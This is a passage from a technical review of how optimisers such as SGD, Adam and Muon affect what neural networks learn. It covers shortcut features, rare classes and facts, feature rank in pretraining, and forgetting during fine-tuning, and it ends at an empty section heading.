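While σ is small, this is close to 2sσ, so σ grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s. The network therefore finishes learning strong components when it has barely started on weak ones. Between components, the loss can plateau near a saddle point, where the slopes are almost zero but the loss is still far above its minimum.

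Spectral descent sets the non-zero singular values of each matrix's update to one, so u and v grow at the same constant rate for every component. Starting near zero, σ equals t² until it reaches s. The component is complete at time √s, so the weakest finishes first, and there are no plateaus. (With steps of fixed size, a finished component keeps jumping around its target, as sign descent does.)

Suppose two components have target strengths 4 and 1, and gradient flow starts with both at 0.01. The strong component reaches half its target at t = 0.75, and the weak one reaches half its target at t = 2.3. Under spectral descent, the weak component reaches its full target at t = 1 and the strong one at t = 2. The table gives the strengths each method has learned at the same loss.

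| Loss | Gradient flow | Spectral descent |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | (1.16, 0.03) | (1, 1) |
| 0.5 | (3.62, 0.07) | (3, 1) |
| 0.05 | (4.00, 0.68) | (3.68, 1) |
| 0 | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |

If training stopped when each network's loss was 4.5, the network trained with spectral descent would give the correct output on an input that involves only the weak component, while the one trained with gradient flow would give an output close to zero. This difference disappears by the end of training, when both methods reach (4, 1), because only one linear map has zero loss.

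### Rare classes

Temporary differences can still matter, because developers often stop training early. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear classifier for data in which some classes are much rarer than others. With the squared loss, each class has its own component. Gradient descent learns the components of common classes faster, while spectral descent learns all of them at the same rate. If the rarest class is rare enough, its loss is higher under gradient flow than under spectral descent, and the gap grows at least in proportion to training time until spectral descent has fitted that class. A similar theorem compares spectral descent with gradient descent that takes steps of fixed length, so the advantage does not come from step length alone.

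Both theorems compare the methods after equal times, so spectral descent may simply be further along in training. One of the paper's examples, with classes that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, suggests that it isn't. According to the paper's formulas, when gradient flow has reduced the overall loss from 0.5 to 0.27, its loss on the rarest class is still 0.36. At the same overall loss, spectral descent has a loss of 0.27 on every class. The two methods then converge to the same solution, as in the two-component example.

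In a linear classifier trained on 100 examples from 20 classes, this time with cross-entropy (the usual classification loss), each method eventually approached the maximum margin in its own norm. Spectral descent reached the best accuracy on rare classes when stopped early, and no other method matched it at any stopping point. When Vasudeva and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs with 20 times as many examples of common classes as of rare ones, Muon's lead was also largest early in training. Small language models trained on children's stories learned rare words faster with Muon than with SGD or Adam, but they learned frequent words faster too, so much of this advantage comes from faster learning overall.

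### How an early lead can become permanent

In the linear examples, learning one component doesn't hinder another. This changes in a non-linear network with the logistic loss, where an example's gradient shrinks as its score grows. A feature that gives nearly all the training examples high scores leaves little gradient for learning anything else.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that SGD can fail in this way. Each input is a long list of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries are the same (the XOR rule), so neither entry alone predicts it. The third entry is a shortcut, or spurious feature, which matches the label in almost every training example but has no part in the rule. A two-layer ReLU network learns this shortcut exponentially fast, and the shortcut then suppresses the growth of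 the weights that would compute XOR. As the inputs get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and to 0% where it doesn't. This happens with about as much data as SGD would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The theorem requires the share of exceptions in the training data to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. Preliminary evidence suggests that with a fixed share, the network eventually learns XOR too but keeps the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar consider only SGD, so their result doesn't establish that another optimiser would avoid the problem, but it does describe one way the order of learning can affect the final network.

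### Finding a shared rule

Simplicity bias helps when the simple solution is also the correct one. Dragutinović and colleagues show this with a routing task, in which a network translates the numbers 1 to 4 from seven input sources to seven output sources. Each input source encodes the numbers with its own four perpendicular vectors, but each number has the same correct output vector for every pair of sources. Each input source has its own encoding matrix and each output source its own decoding matrix, but all share one 64 × 64 matrix in the middle.

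Training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations, connecting each input source to the output source with the same number and to the next one. The network can handle these 14 by converting every input into a common code, which would also work for the other 35. Or it can memorise each combination separately, since the middle matrix is large enough.

SGD and spectral descent both fit the training combinations perfectly, but only SGD's network gives the correct outputs for combinations left out of training. Its middle matrix has a rank of about 4, one direction per symbol, while spectral descent's matrix has a much higher effective rank. This difference remains at the end of training.

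The explanation is again a difference in growth rates. A common code receives gradient from all 14 combinations, whereas a code for one combination receives it only from that combination's examples. Under gradient descent, the common code therefore grows exponentially faster and fits the data before the separate codes develop. Orthogonalisation removes this advantage, so other factors, such as the random starting weights, determine which code develops.

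It is less clear how much of this applies to Muon. The routing experiment used spectral descent without momentum, in batches with one example per combination. Li and colleagues had shown that momentum can change which solution this method reaches on small batches.

Dragutinović and colleagues therefore also tested Muon itself, on a small transformer with two layers. Each layer had two attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a sequence. The network learned to continue sequences that go round a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size, so that steps of +3 give 1, 4, 7, 2 and so on. The training sequences used steps of +1, +2, +3, −1 and −3, but not −2. When trained with SGD, the network predicted sequences with steps of −2 almost as well as those with steps of +2, but when trained with Muon, it predicted them poorly. The same difference appeared when −1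 was left out instead, and when each layer had three or four heads.

The SGD-trained transformer relied mainly on one head, while the Muon-trained one used both more equally. This matches a theorem in the same paper, which shows that in a simplified form of attention, gradient flow develops the heads one after another and spectral descent develops them all together. Dragutinović and colleagues also tried to make the Muon-trained model learn in sequence. Changing the order of the data did not help, but forcing the weights to develop in order did, which is fairly good evidence that the order of learning contributes to the failure. With SGD, the transformer learned nothing until the researchers set the learning rate five times higher for the first layer than for the second.

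### A digit and a pixel

In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits, adding one bright pixel to each image in a position that depended on the digit. The digit's shape and the pixel's position each predicted the label perfectly, so the network could use either or both. Nothing in the training data showed that the pixel was the wrong feature. Goal misgeneralization involves the same kind of ambiguity about what training was meant to teach.

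The test images had the pixel in the position for a different digit, so that a trained network's answers would show which feature it used. More of the network's answers followed the digit with SGD, and more followed the pixel with Muon. Training was then extended from 10 passes through the data to 100, in case a network relies on the digit at first and switches to the pixel later. SGD's network continued to follow the digit more often.

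Dragutinović and colleagues then varied the brightness of the pixel and tested the networks on images without it. SGD was more accurate than Muon when the pixel was dim, but Muon overtook it as the pixel became brighter. They conclude that neither optimiser is better at avoiding shortcuts in general. In their account, SGD concentrates on the dominant feature, which is the digit when the pixel is dim and the pixel when it is bright. Muon learns both features at similar rates, which lowers its accuracy relative to SGD when the digit is dominant and raises it when the pixel is dominant.

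They tried several learning rates for each optimiser, but the brightness comparison has another weakness because it uses the highest accuracy each network reached on images without the pixel at any time during training. A developer who didn't know about the pixel couldn't choose to stop training at that point, and the networks may have had different training losses when they reached their highest accuracy. The reversal therefore shows what each optimiser could achieve with ideal early stopping. The test with misplaced pixels is better evidence of a lasting difference because it includes networks from the end of a long run.

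### Adam and richer features

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports several experiments in which SGD's simplicity bias was harmful and Adam did better. Its theory concerns data in three clusters. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two on the right, one high and one low. A straight vertical boundary separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left-hand cluster.

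Gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network provably aligns every unit with the horizontal axis, which produces a straight boundary. Sign descent, which is Adam without its averages, aligns the units for the right-hand class diagonally and produces a bent boundary. This happens because the gradient's vertical part is smaller than its horizontal part, and taking the sign makes the two equal in size. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified loss. In simulations, the bent boundary improved accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

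The maximum-margin theorems could not have predicted this result, because in a separable version of the problem the straight and bent boundaries are both stationary points for either optimiser. The analysis therefore has to follow the whole of training.

The difference was larger when they trained networks to separate images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2. The 0s were marked with a small red patch, and the 1s and 2s with a green patch. They trained with each optimiser until the loss reached 0.005, then swapped the colours in the test images. Adam's network classified 86% correctly and SGD's 67%. They compared the networks at the same loss, but used only one learning rate for each optimiser.

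In a synthetic task, the label depended on a combination of eight entries, and one extra entry, the shortcut, matched the label 90% of the time. At comparable training loss, Adam's networks reached 97.9% accuracy on new data and SGD's reached 89.6%. A gap remained at the end of training, after 80,000 passes through the data. Adam's networks learned the shortcut early and later largely lost it, whereas SGD's kept it. With a common default scale for the starting weights, the gap at comparable loss fell from about 8 points to 2.

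Vasudeva and colleagues then used four public datasets with known shortcuts. In one, birds usually appear against a matching background of land or water, so a model can classify the bird by its background. In another, a model judging whether one sentence contradicts another can look for words like "not". They grouped the test data by label and shortcut. A model that relies on the shortcut does badly on groups where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so they reported accuracy on the worst group as well as the average over groups.

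| Task | Shortcut | Average: SGD | Average: Adam | Worst group: SGD | Worst group: Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | Background | 85.7% | 86.3% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 93.7% | 94.1% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 80.2% | 81.8% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 73.0% | 83.7% | 43.7% | 69.6% |

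The differences on the two image tasks are no larger than the variation between runs. On toxic comments, SGD was also 11 points worse on average, so its models may have trained less well. The task with pairs of sentences is more informative, because the averages are close while the results for the worst groups differ by 13 points. However, the tuning was uneven, because Vasudeva and colleagues tried two learning rates for Adam on each dataset but used a single one for SGD.

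In the later work on Muon, Vasudeva and colleagues repeated the sentence and hair-colour tasks after searching extensively over each optimiser's settings. Average accuracy was again similar, and SGD was again less accurate on the worst group than Muon and Shampoo. Adam did slightly better than Muon on the sentences and about equally well on hair colour after longer training. SGD's disadvantage on these tasks is therefore probably not due to poor tuning. Researchers in both studies chose their models by accuracy on the worst group of a validation set, which requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

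Networks trained with Adam rely less on shortcuts than those trained with SGD, but they still rely on them. In the Dominoes task, each image shows a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. The photograph determines the label, and the digit matches it 95% of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of digit and vehicle that the network classified least accurately. It was 1% with SGD and 14% with Adam. Guessing would give 50%, so both networks were mostly following the digit. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose to 71% for SGD and 85% for Adam. Both networks, and especially the one trained with Adam, had therefore learned more about cars and trucks than their original answers showed.

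### Is the dominant feature the explanation?

The account by Dragutinović and colleagues could reconcile these results with their own. SGD would do better when the intended feature is dominant, and Muon or Adam when the shortcut is. An experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues lets us check which feature dominates. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits, with each digit appearing in its usual colour 99% of the time. The strongest components of the images corresponded to colour, and digit shape appeared only in weaker ones. As the account predicts, networks trained with Muon learned to classify digits in unusual colours much sooner than those trained with normalised gradient descent with momentum.

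However, "dominant" can mean different things. A bright pixel dominates because its value is large. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, the shortcut is no larger than the other entries, and it dominates because a single entry is easier to learn than a combination of two. The account would need one measure that covers both size and simplicity to predict a result in advance. The brightness experiment is the best evidence for the account so far, because the researchers changed only one thing.

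A voting task in Zhang and Liu's *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) goes against the account. The label is the majority of 17 independent signs, each only weakly informative. One stronger cue matches the label about 90% of the time in training and half the time in testing. The cue is clearly the dominant feature, so Muon should depend on it least, but Muon depended on it most. When the cue pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was 25% with Muon, 36% with SGD with momentum and 38% with Adam. With the cue removed from training, all three reached about 80% overall, so the networks were able to learn from the signs.

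Muon may have no advantage on the voting task because it balances the singular values of a matrix, and separate cues don't always correspond to separate singular values. For a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient has only one non-zero singular value, however many cues there are, so spectral descent leaves the cues in the same proportions as gradient descent does. This would not explain why Muon does worse on the task.

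Muon did better on another task by Zhang and Liu, where the label is the product of two signs. There are three possible pairs of signs. The first determines the label in 60% of examples, the second in 30% and the third in 10%. A cue matches the label in about 65% of training examples. The table gives the results for both tasks.

| Accuracy | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, when the cue is wrong | 36% | 38% | 25% |
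| Pairs, when the cue is wrong | 82% | 72% | 83% |
| Pairs, rarest pair | 56% | 56% | 68% |
| Pairs, rarest pair, with noise weights fixed | 85% | 89% | 84% |

Muon's lead on the rarest pair fits the theory that it learns rare components sooner, but the last row shows that rarity alone doesn't explain it. Most of the inputs in this task are random noise, which a network can use to memorise training examples. When Zhang and Liu repeated the training with the first-layer weights for these inputs fixed at their starting values, all three optimisers improved greatly and Muon's lead over SGD disappeared, although the rare pair was as rare as before. Muon's lead therefore depended on the network being able to fit noise, which isn't part of the theory of balanced learning. In an earlier set of runs on the same task, Muon's models were also extremely overconfident when wrong, with an average test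 loss of 48 compared with 0.6 for SGD.

The two tasks differ in cue strength and noise, among other things, and Zhang and Liu report results from only three random seeds. But the voting result rules out the simple version of the account, in which Muon always relies less than SGD on a dominant shortcut.

### Rules without a shortcut

A preference for simple features can also affect tasks where no simple feature helps. Zhang and Liu trained networks to compute parity, the product of k signs, from noisy observations of each sign. Knowing all but one of the signs doesn't help predict the label, so the network can't start with an approximate answer and improve it.

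All three optimisers did well with up to eight signs, and all failed with 13 or more. With nine to 12 signs, SGD with momentum did best. Its accuracy with ten signs was 85%, compared with 78% for Adam and 75% for Muon. With eleven it was 63%, compared with 56% for Adam and 52% for Muon, even though training accuracy, averaged over the selected pass through the data, was about 79% for each. As in the routing task, SGD's networks did better on new examples after a similar fit to the training data. Muon's results are less certain, because its best learning rate for these numbers of signs was always the lowest one tested, and a lower one might have been better.

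On some tasks, the choice of optimiser made no difference. Zhang and Liu built a task in which 3,044 of the 3,124 inputs were irrelevant, and half of the examples required an especially complicated combination of the rest. On those examples, all 20 optimiser configurations scored between 49.9% and 50.5%, no better than guessing. Holding the first-layer weights for the irrelevant inputs fixed raised accuracy to between 68% and 71% for SGD, Adam and Muon. This also reduced the number of trainable weights by 97%, so the improvement might come partly from having fewer weights to adjust.

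These experiments mostly compare SGD with a newer method, but developers of large language models generally don't use SGD. Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train with it at large scale, because training becomes unstable. Developers usually choose between Adam and Muon, and the theory predicts a smaller difference between those two. In a two-layer linear network with diagonal matrices, sign descent (a simplified Adam) follows exactly the same path as spectral descent (a simplified Muon), so both lose gradient descent's simplicity bias. The experimental results are mixed. On the Dominoes task, Muon led Adam early in training and ended at a similar accuracy. Muon was 12 points ahead on Zhang and Liu's rarest pair, but 14 points behind on votes with a misleading cue.

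## Pretraining with different optimisers

The small networks in the experiments on shortcuts and rare patterns each learned one narrow task. Pretraining, the first and longest stage in building a large model, uses broad data such as a million labelled photographs or billions of words from the web. Several research groups have pretrained the same networks with different optimisers and looked for differences other than in the loss. Most groups gave every optimiser the same amount of training, so the one that learned faster also finished with a lower loss.

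### Damaged photographs and misspelt text

Ruan and colleagues pretrained two image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. ViT-S, with 22 million weights, is a transformer. They also pretrained two language models on web text, GPT-2 with 124 million weights and GPT-2 Medium with 354 million. For each network, they kept the data and the length of training the same and tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser. They did not train the language models with SGD because it works poorly for such models.

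They then tested the networks on damaged inputs. The images had 15 kinds of damage, including noise and blur, at five strengths. The text had typing errors, such as missing letters or letters replaced by their neighbours on the keyboard. For text, the table gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Network and test | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
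| ResNet-18, accuracy on damaged images | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on damaged images | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2, perplexity on misspelt text | – | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium, perplexity on misspelt text | – | 33.6 | 31.9 |

Muon has the best average in every row, but on ResNet-18 its lead over SGD is about the size of the variation between runs. SGD was slightly ahead there on blurred images (27.2% against 27.1%) and digital distortions (37.8% against 37.6%). Adam trailed both by more than three points. The Muon run on this network was also partly an SGD run, because SGD trained the weights that Muon doesn't handle. For ViT-S, AdamW trained those weights.

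Ruan and colleagues tested how well the image features transfer by freezing each network and training only a new linear classifier on its final features. The new tasks were to recognise dishes, flowers, cars and types of land in satellite images. Muon's features gave the highest accuracy in all eight combinations of network and task, beating the next best optimiser by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points. The language models pretrained with Muon also had lower perplexity after fine-tuning on instructions.

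### Margins and effective rank

To see where the robustness might come from, the researchers fitted a linear probe to each layer of the transformers, which predicts the network's output scores from that layer's features. They then computed the margin, here the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. In the last layer of ViT-S, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. Muon also led in most other layers. In GPT-2 Medium the difference was tiny, at −3.04 for Muon and −3.07 for Adam, averaged over layers. (These margins are negative because many words can plausibly come next, so the true one often isn't the model's first choice.)

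Unlike the margin in the maximum-margin theorems, this measure is not divided by the size of the weights, so doubling all of a network's output scores would double the measure without changing any of the network's answers.

They also measured the effective rank of the features. If σᵢ are the singular values of a matrix whose rows are the features of many inputs, and qᵢ is σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squares, then

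$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i\Big)$$

This measure equals k when the features use k directions equally. Averaged over layers, it was 16.0 for GPT-2 trained with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. For ViT-S, it was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam, though it was higher with SGD than with Muon in layers 7 to 10. For GPT-2 Medium, which was trained only once with each optimiser, the values were close, at 29.7 with Muon and 28.3 with Adam.

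Ruan and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps features transfer to new tasks, but their own ViT-S results only partly support this. SGD's features had a higher effective rank than Adam's but gave lower accuracy on cars (40% against 45%) and dishes (69% against 72%), so effective rank alone does not determine how well features transfer.

### How much a lower loss would explain

The comparison uses equal budgets, so it is unclear how much of Muon's advantage on damaged inputs comes from a lower loss. The paper's tables don't include scores on clean inputs, so readers can't subtract this effect.

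On misspelt text, the GPT-2 model trained with Muon had a perplexity of 37.9, against 39.7 with Adam, which is a difference of 0.047 in loss. As a rough comparison, *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports losses on ordinary validation text of 2.895 with Muon and 2.943 with AdamW, a difference of 0.048, for models with 1.2 billion weights and equal training budgets. If the two GPT-2 models differed by as much on clean text, Muon's lower loss there would account for its whole advantage on misspelt text. A fairer test would give Muon a shorter run, with its own complete learning-rate schedule, that ended at Adam's validation loss, and then compare the two models on misspelt text.

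### A margin theorem at matched loss

Ruan and colleagues do compare the optimisers at equal loss in a theoretical analysis of a linear classifier. Its classes come in m groups of n, as beagles and golden retrievers might be two classes in a group of dogs. Each class has a single input with two non-zero values, a in a position shared by the whole group and b in a position unique to the class, where a is no larger than b. All classes are equally common. The weights start at zero, the steps are infinitely small and there is no momentum, so Adam becomes sign descent and Muon becomes spectral descent.

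Because the classes are so symmetrical, two numbers describe everything the classifier has learned. One, u, measures how well it separates classes within a group, and the other, v, how well it separates the groups. The loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+(n-1)e^{-u}+n(m-1)e^{-q}\big),\qquad q=\frac{(n-1)u+v}{n}$$

Here u is the correct class's lead over the other classes in its group, and q is its lead over classes in other groups. The closest rival is always in the same group, so u is also the margin. The ratio v/u stays constant during training for both optimisers:

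$$\text{Muon: }\sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}}\qquad\qquad \text{Adam: }1+\frac{an}{b}$$

Adam's ratio is always larger than Muon's. Adam separates the groups more, so it can reach a given loss with less separation between classes in the same group, and therefore a smaller margin. With ten groups of ten classes and a = b = 1, the ratios are 3.3 for Muon and 11 for Adam. At a loss of 0.1, the margins are 5.7 for Muon and 4.6 for Adam. The matrix of output scores has an effective rank of 54 with Muon and 14 with Adam, and a second theorem proves that this ordering holds at any loss.

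Gradient descent's ratio changes during training. When there are many groups with many classes in each, Muon provably has a larger margin and effective rank than gradient descent until the loss becomes extremely small, far below what ordinary pretraining reaches.

The result is clear evidence that geometry affects more than speed, since the classifiers differ at the same loss. It is weaker evidence about damaged photographs, because Muon's larger margin does not mean that an input has to move further before it is misclassified. Within a group, both classifiers give the highest score to the class whose own entry in the input is largest, so Muon's extra margin makes the classifier more confident without changing which class scores highest. In the example with 100 classes, an input has to move a Euclidean distance of 0.71 before another class from its group outscores the correct one, whichever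 optimiser trained the classifier. For a class from another group, the distance is 0.87 with Muon and 1 with Adam.

The researchers support their assumption about groups by showing that the input features of ViT-S and GPT-2 form blocks of similar classes or words. But their model has no hidden layers and no variation within a class, so it can't show how an optimiser shapes the features of a deep network.

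### Rare facts

In language, a few words and facts are very common and a huge number are rare. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, argue that Muon's advantage over Adam comes largely from learning the rare ones better. They treat some of a transformer's weight matrices as associative memories. Such a matrix turns a vector for "the capital of France" into one for "Paris". It is the sum of many simple matrices, one for each fact it stores.

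Suppose a matrix has to store two facts, one of which is three times as common in the training data as the other. If each fact's vectors lie along a different coordinate axis, the update starts out as a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1. Muon replaces both entries with 1, which strengthens the two facts equally. Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, does the same.

Now suppose the common fact's vectors point along (1, 1) and the rare fact's along (1, −1). The update becomes the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Sign descent removes the weaker direction from this matrix, as in the earlier comparison of updates, so at first it strengthens only the common fact. Muon still strengthens both equally. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a one-layer memory with unbalanced classes. Muon learns the classes evenly however their vectors are arranged, while Adam can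 learn them very unevenly, depending on the arrangement.

To find out where this matters in a transformer, they trained a language model with 160 million weights for 10,000 steps, using Muon for some of its matrices and Adam for the others. In each attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which earlier words the model draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. Feed-forward matrices then process each position separately. Earlier research had found much of a model's factual knowledge in the value, output and feed-forward matrices.

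| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Query and key | 3.893 |
| Value and output | 3.764 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 |
| All | 3.565 |

The matrices that act as memories account for 94% of Muon's gain. Using Muon for the query and key matrices helped little, although they contain as many weights as the value and output matrices. The same pattern appeared in a model with 700 million weights. Muon also gave the memory matrices more even singular values than Adam did, throughout training and across ten random seeds. But it did the same to the query and key matrices, so more even singular values don't always lower the loss.

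On a separate task with facts that appeared at very different frequencies, both optimisers learned the common facts well, and Muon learned the rare ones better. This fits the theory, but Muon may have been further along in training, as it was in the loss table. For a linear classifier, Vasudeva and colleagues' formulas show that spectral descent has an advantage on rare classes even at equal overall loss. For language models, the evidence so far compares optimisers after equal amounts of training rather than at equal loss.

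### What models do with extra width

A feed-forward layer expands each position's features into a wider list of numbers and then compresses them again. A wider layer could represent more, but only if training makes use of the added room. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, measured how this depends on the optimiser. They trained models based on a 160-million-weight transformer, varied the width of the feed-forward layers eightfold, and calculated what they call the hard rank of the features:

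$$R=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where pᵢ is the share of the features' variance in direction i. The hard rank gives less credit to weak directions than the effective rank does. With shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, for example, the hard rank is 1.9, while the entropy formula gives 2.6.

They then fitted a power law, in which R is proportional to the width raised to an exponent β, separately for common and rare tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). On rare tokens, β was 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon, so doubling the width raised the hard rank by about 36% with AdamW and roughly doubled it with Muon. The gap was wider for mid-frequency tokens, where the exponents were 0.24 and 0.93. In larger models, based on 350 million weights, the exponents for rare tokens were 0.39 and 1.13, though these fits used only four widths. Tuning AdamW's learning rate did not close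 the gap.

All these models had the same amount of training, but their perplexities differed. To check whether AdamW was merely behind, Jha and Reagen trained it for twice as long, which brought its perplexity close to that of models trained with Dion. Dion orthogonalises updates as Muon does, but only in a limited number of directions, here a sixteenth of the total. After the longer AdamW training, β on rare tokens was 0.18 for AdamW and 0.40 for Dion, and over all tokens it was 0.03 and 0.50. The longer training had lowered AdamW's exponents, because the widest networks lost rank fastest, so AdamW was not simply approaching Dion's result more slowly.

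This is good evidence that models with similar perplexity can have different features, but the comparison at equal perplexity used a restricted relative of Muon, and the AdamW models had seen twice as much text. The power law also fitted the AdamW results badly. After the longer training, width explained only 1% of the variation in hard rank over all tokens, so AdamW's exponent of 0.03 is better read as showing no clear trend.

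The finding is compatible with Volkova and colleagues' formula, in which all optimisers share the same exponents, because that formula predicts the loss, while the hard rank describes the features behind it. An exponent also describes how quickly the rank grows with width, not how high it is. Finding out whether AdamW's unused width makes the models worse would require testing what they have learned about rare words.

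### Equal pretraining loss, different abilities

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that models with equal pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks. They used artificial text, generated by rules or by another language model, so that they could calculate the true probability of every word and hence the lowest possible loss. They trained models with between 2 million and 730 million weights to fill in missing words. Models that reach the lowest possible loss all make the best possible predictions, so any remaining difference between them must lie in how they represent the text.

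They found three such differences. When training continued after the loss had levelled off, accuracy on later tasks kept rising. Larger models did better on these tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss. When the researchers added a training objective designed to worsen performance on later tasks, the resulting models did worse despite having the same loss. They also considered a hypothetical model that looks up the exact probabilities in a table. Its loss would be the lowest possible, but a linear classifier did better with the features of real trained models than with these probabilities.

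The study is often relevant to arguments about optimisers, but all its transformers used AdamW, so it did not compare Adam with SGD or any other common alternative. The results show that the training procedure affects which abilities a model acquires at a given loss. The effect was clearest at the lowest possible loss, and models of natural text are far from that point.

Liu and colleagues proposed flatness as the explanation. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. Among models with the same loss, the flatter ones did better on later tasks. The researchers also proved that the noise in SGD's small batches pushes it towards flatter solutions.

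Later evidence gives less support to flatness as a predictor of performance. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that among fine-tuned models with matched loss, a measure of flatness did not reliably predict which would do better on practical tasks. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* compares Muon and Adam on networks with geometric symmetries built in. In classifying three-dimensional shapes, Muon gave better results with every architecture, although its solutions were less flat, with higher curvature. Muon also produced weights and features of higher rank, as it does in language models.

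The most direct successor to the 2022 work is Nexus, the method that Chen and colleagues designed to steer training towards weights that suit all the data sources at once. Their theory treats each source, and each later task, as a bowl-shaped loss with its own lowest point. If the tasks come from the same distribution, the expected loss on a new one is

$$L_{\text{new}}=L_{\text{train}}+\frac{a\,\sigma^2}{K}$$

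where a is the steepness of the bowls, K is the number of sources, and σ² measures how far apart their lowest points are. Two models with the same training loss can therefore differ on new tasks if σ² differs.

Chen and colleagues also compared Nexus and Muon with plain AdamW on 3-billion-parameter models. Nexus lowered the pretraining loss by only 0.004 but raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 3.2 percentage points. Muon lowered the loss by 0.029 and raised accuracy by 2.3 points. They attribute Muon's improvement mainly to its lower loss, so at this scale its better scores, unlike those of Nexus, seem to result mostly from faster learning. The Muon result helps fill a gap in the large comparison by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which included no models trained under a different norm.

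### Impressions of Kimi K2

Some users believe they can notice the optimiser's effect in finished products. Their usual example is Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, Moonshot chose Muon because a model trained with it learns more from the same amount of text than one trained with AdamW. The company had to modify Muon because the scores inside the attention layers tended to grow out of control more often than with AdamW.

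Kellogg (2025), in *Optimizers are more important than we thought*, wrote that K2 "really is different" and credited both the optimiser and the later stages of training. For the optimiser's effect, he cited the position paper by Pascanu and colleagues, whose demonstrations use small networks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a review titled *Kimi K2*, called the model "refreshingly different" and said it was plausibly the best available for creative writing.

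These impressions may well be accurate, but we can't tell from them why K2 is different. Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens of its own mixture of data, then trained it further in several stages, which included artificial examples of using software tools and a round of reinforcement learning. Other developers used different data and different later stages, and the later stages directly train a model's tone and style. Neither writer could compare K2 with a version that differed only in its optimiser.

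Besides K2, the large models trained with Muon include GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, from two other Chinese developers, according to Ruan and colleagues. If Muon gave models a recognisable manner, all three should share it, and readers should be able to tell their writing from that of models trained with AdamW without being told which model wrote it. Even that would be indirect evidence, because developers who use Muon may have other practices in common. To isolate the optimiser's effect, a developer would have to pretrain two models on the same data to the same loss, one with Muon and one with AdamW, and give both the same further training.

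## Fine-tuning: what a model learns and what it forgets

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as solved maths problems or conversations with an assistant. It changes the same weights that store what the model learned in pretraining, so as the model gains new abilities it can lose old ones, a loss researchers call forgetting. The choice of optimiser can matter in pretraining, where it affects the weights that fine-tuning starts from, and again in fine-tuning, where many different weight changes fit the new examples and the optimiser affects which one the model ends up with.

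### Learning digits in sequence

In one test, Pascanu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on three tasks in a row, using SGD, AdamW or Shampoo. All three tasks used the same images of handwritten digits, but each rearranged the pixels in its own fixed order. The researchers tuned each optimiser separately, used the same starting weights for all three, and chose when to stop training on each task by its test error. After the last task, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best average results across the three tasks. The researchers attribute this to less forgetting, since early stopping had let every optimiser learn each task well. But the average doesn't fully separate forgetting from initial learning, because a network that learned each task slightly better would also score higher.

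The second, clearer test trained a network on only the digits 0 and 1, then only 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through the data for each pair. With Adam, the network ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it also kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate the difference, so overly large steps do not fully explain it.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a gradient gives the slope for each weight as if all the other weights were fixed. When several weights could correct the same error, gradient descent moves them all, overshoots, and has to correct itself later. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that this wasted movement spreads the network's features over more directions than the task needs, leaving less room for later tasks. Unlike Adam's preconditioner, Shampoo's accounts for how weights interact. In the test with rearranged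 pixels, Shampoo's features did have a lower effective rank.

This explanation is hard to extend to Muon. Shampoo without its accumulated history takes the same step as Muon without momentum, yet Ruan and colleagues found that Muon gives features a higher effective rank than Adam does. Either the accumulated history matters a great deal, or something other than a low effective rank protects the earlier tasks.

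### Measuring learning and forgetting together

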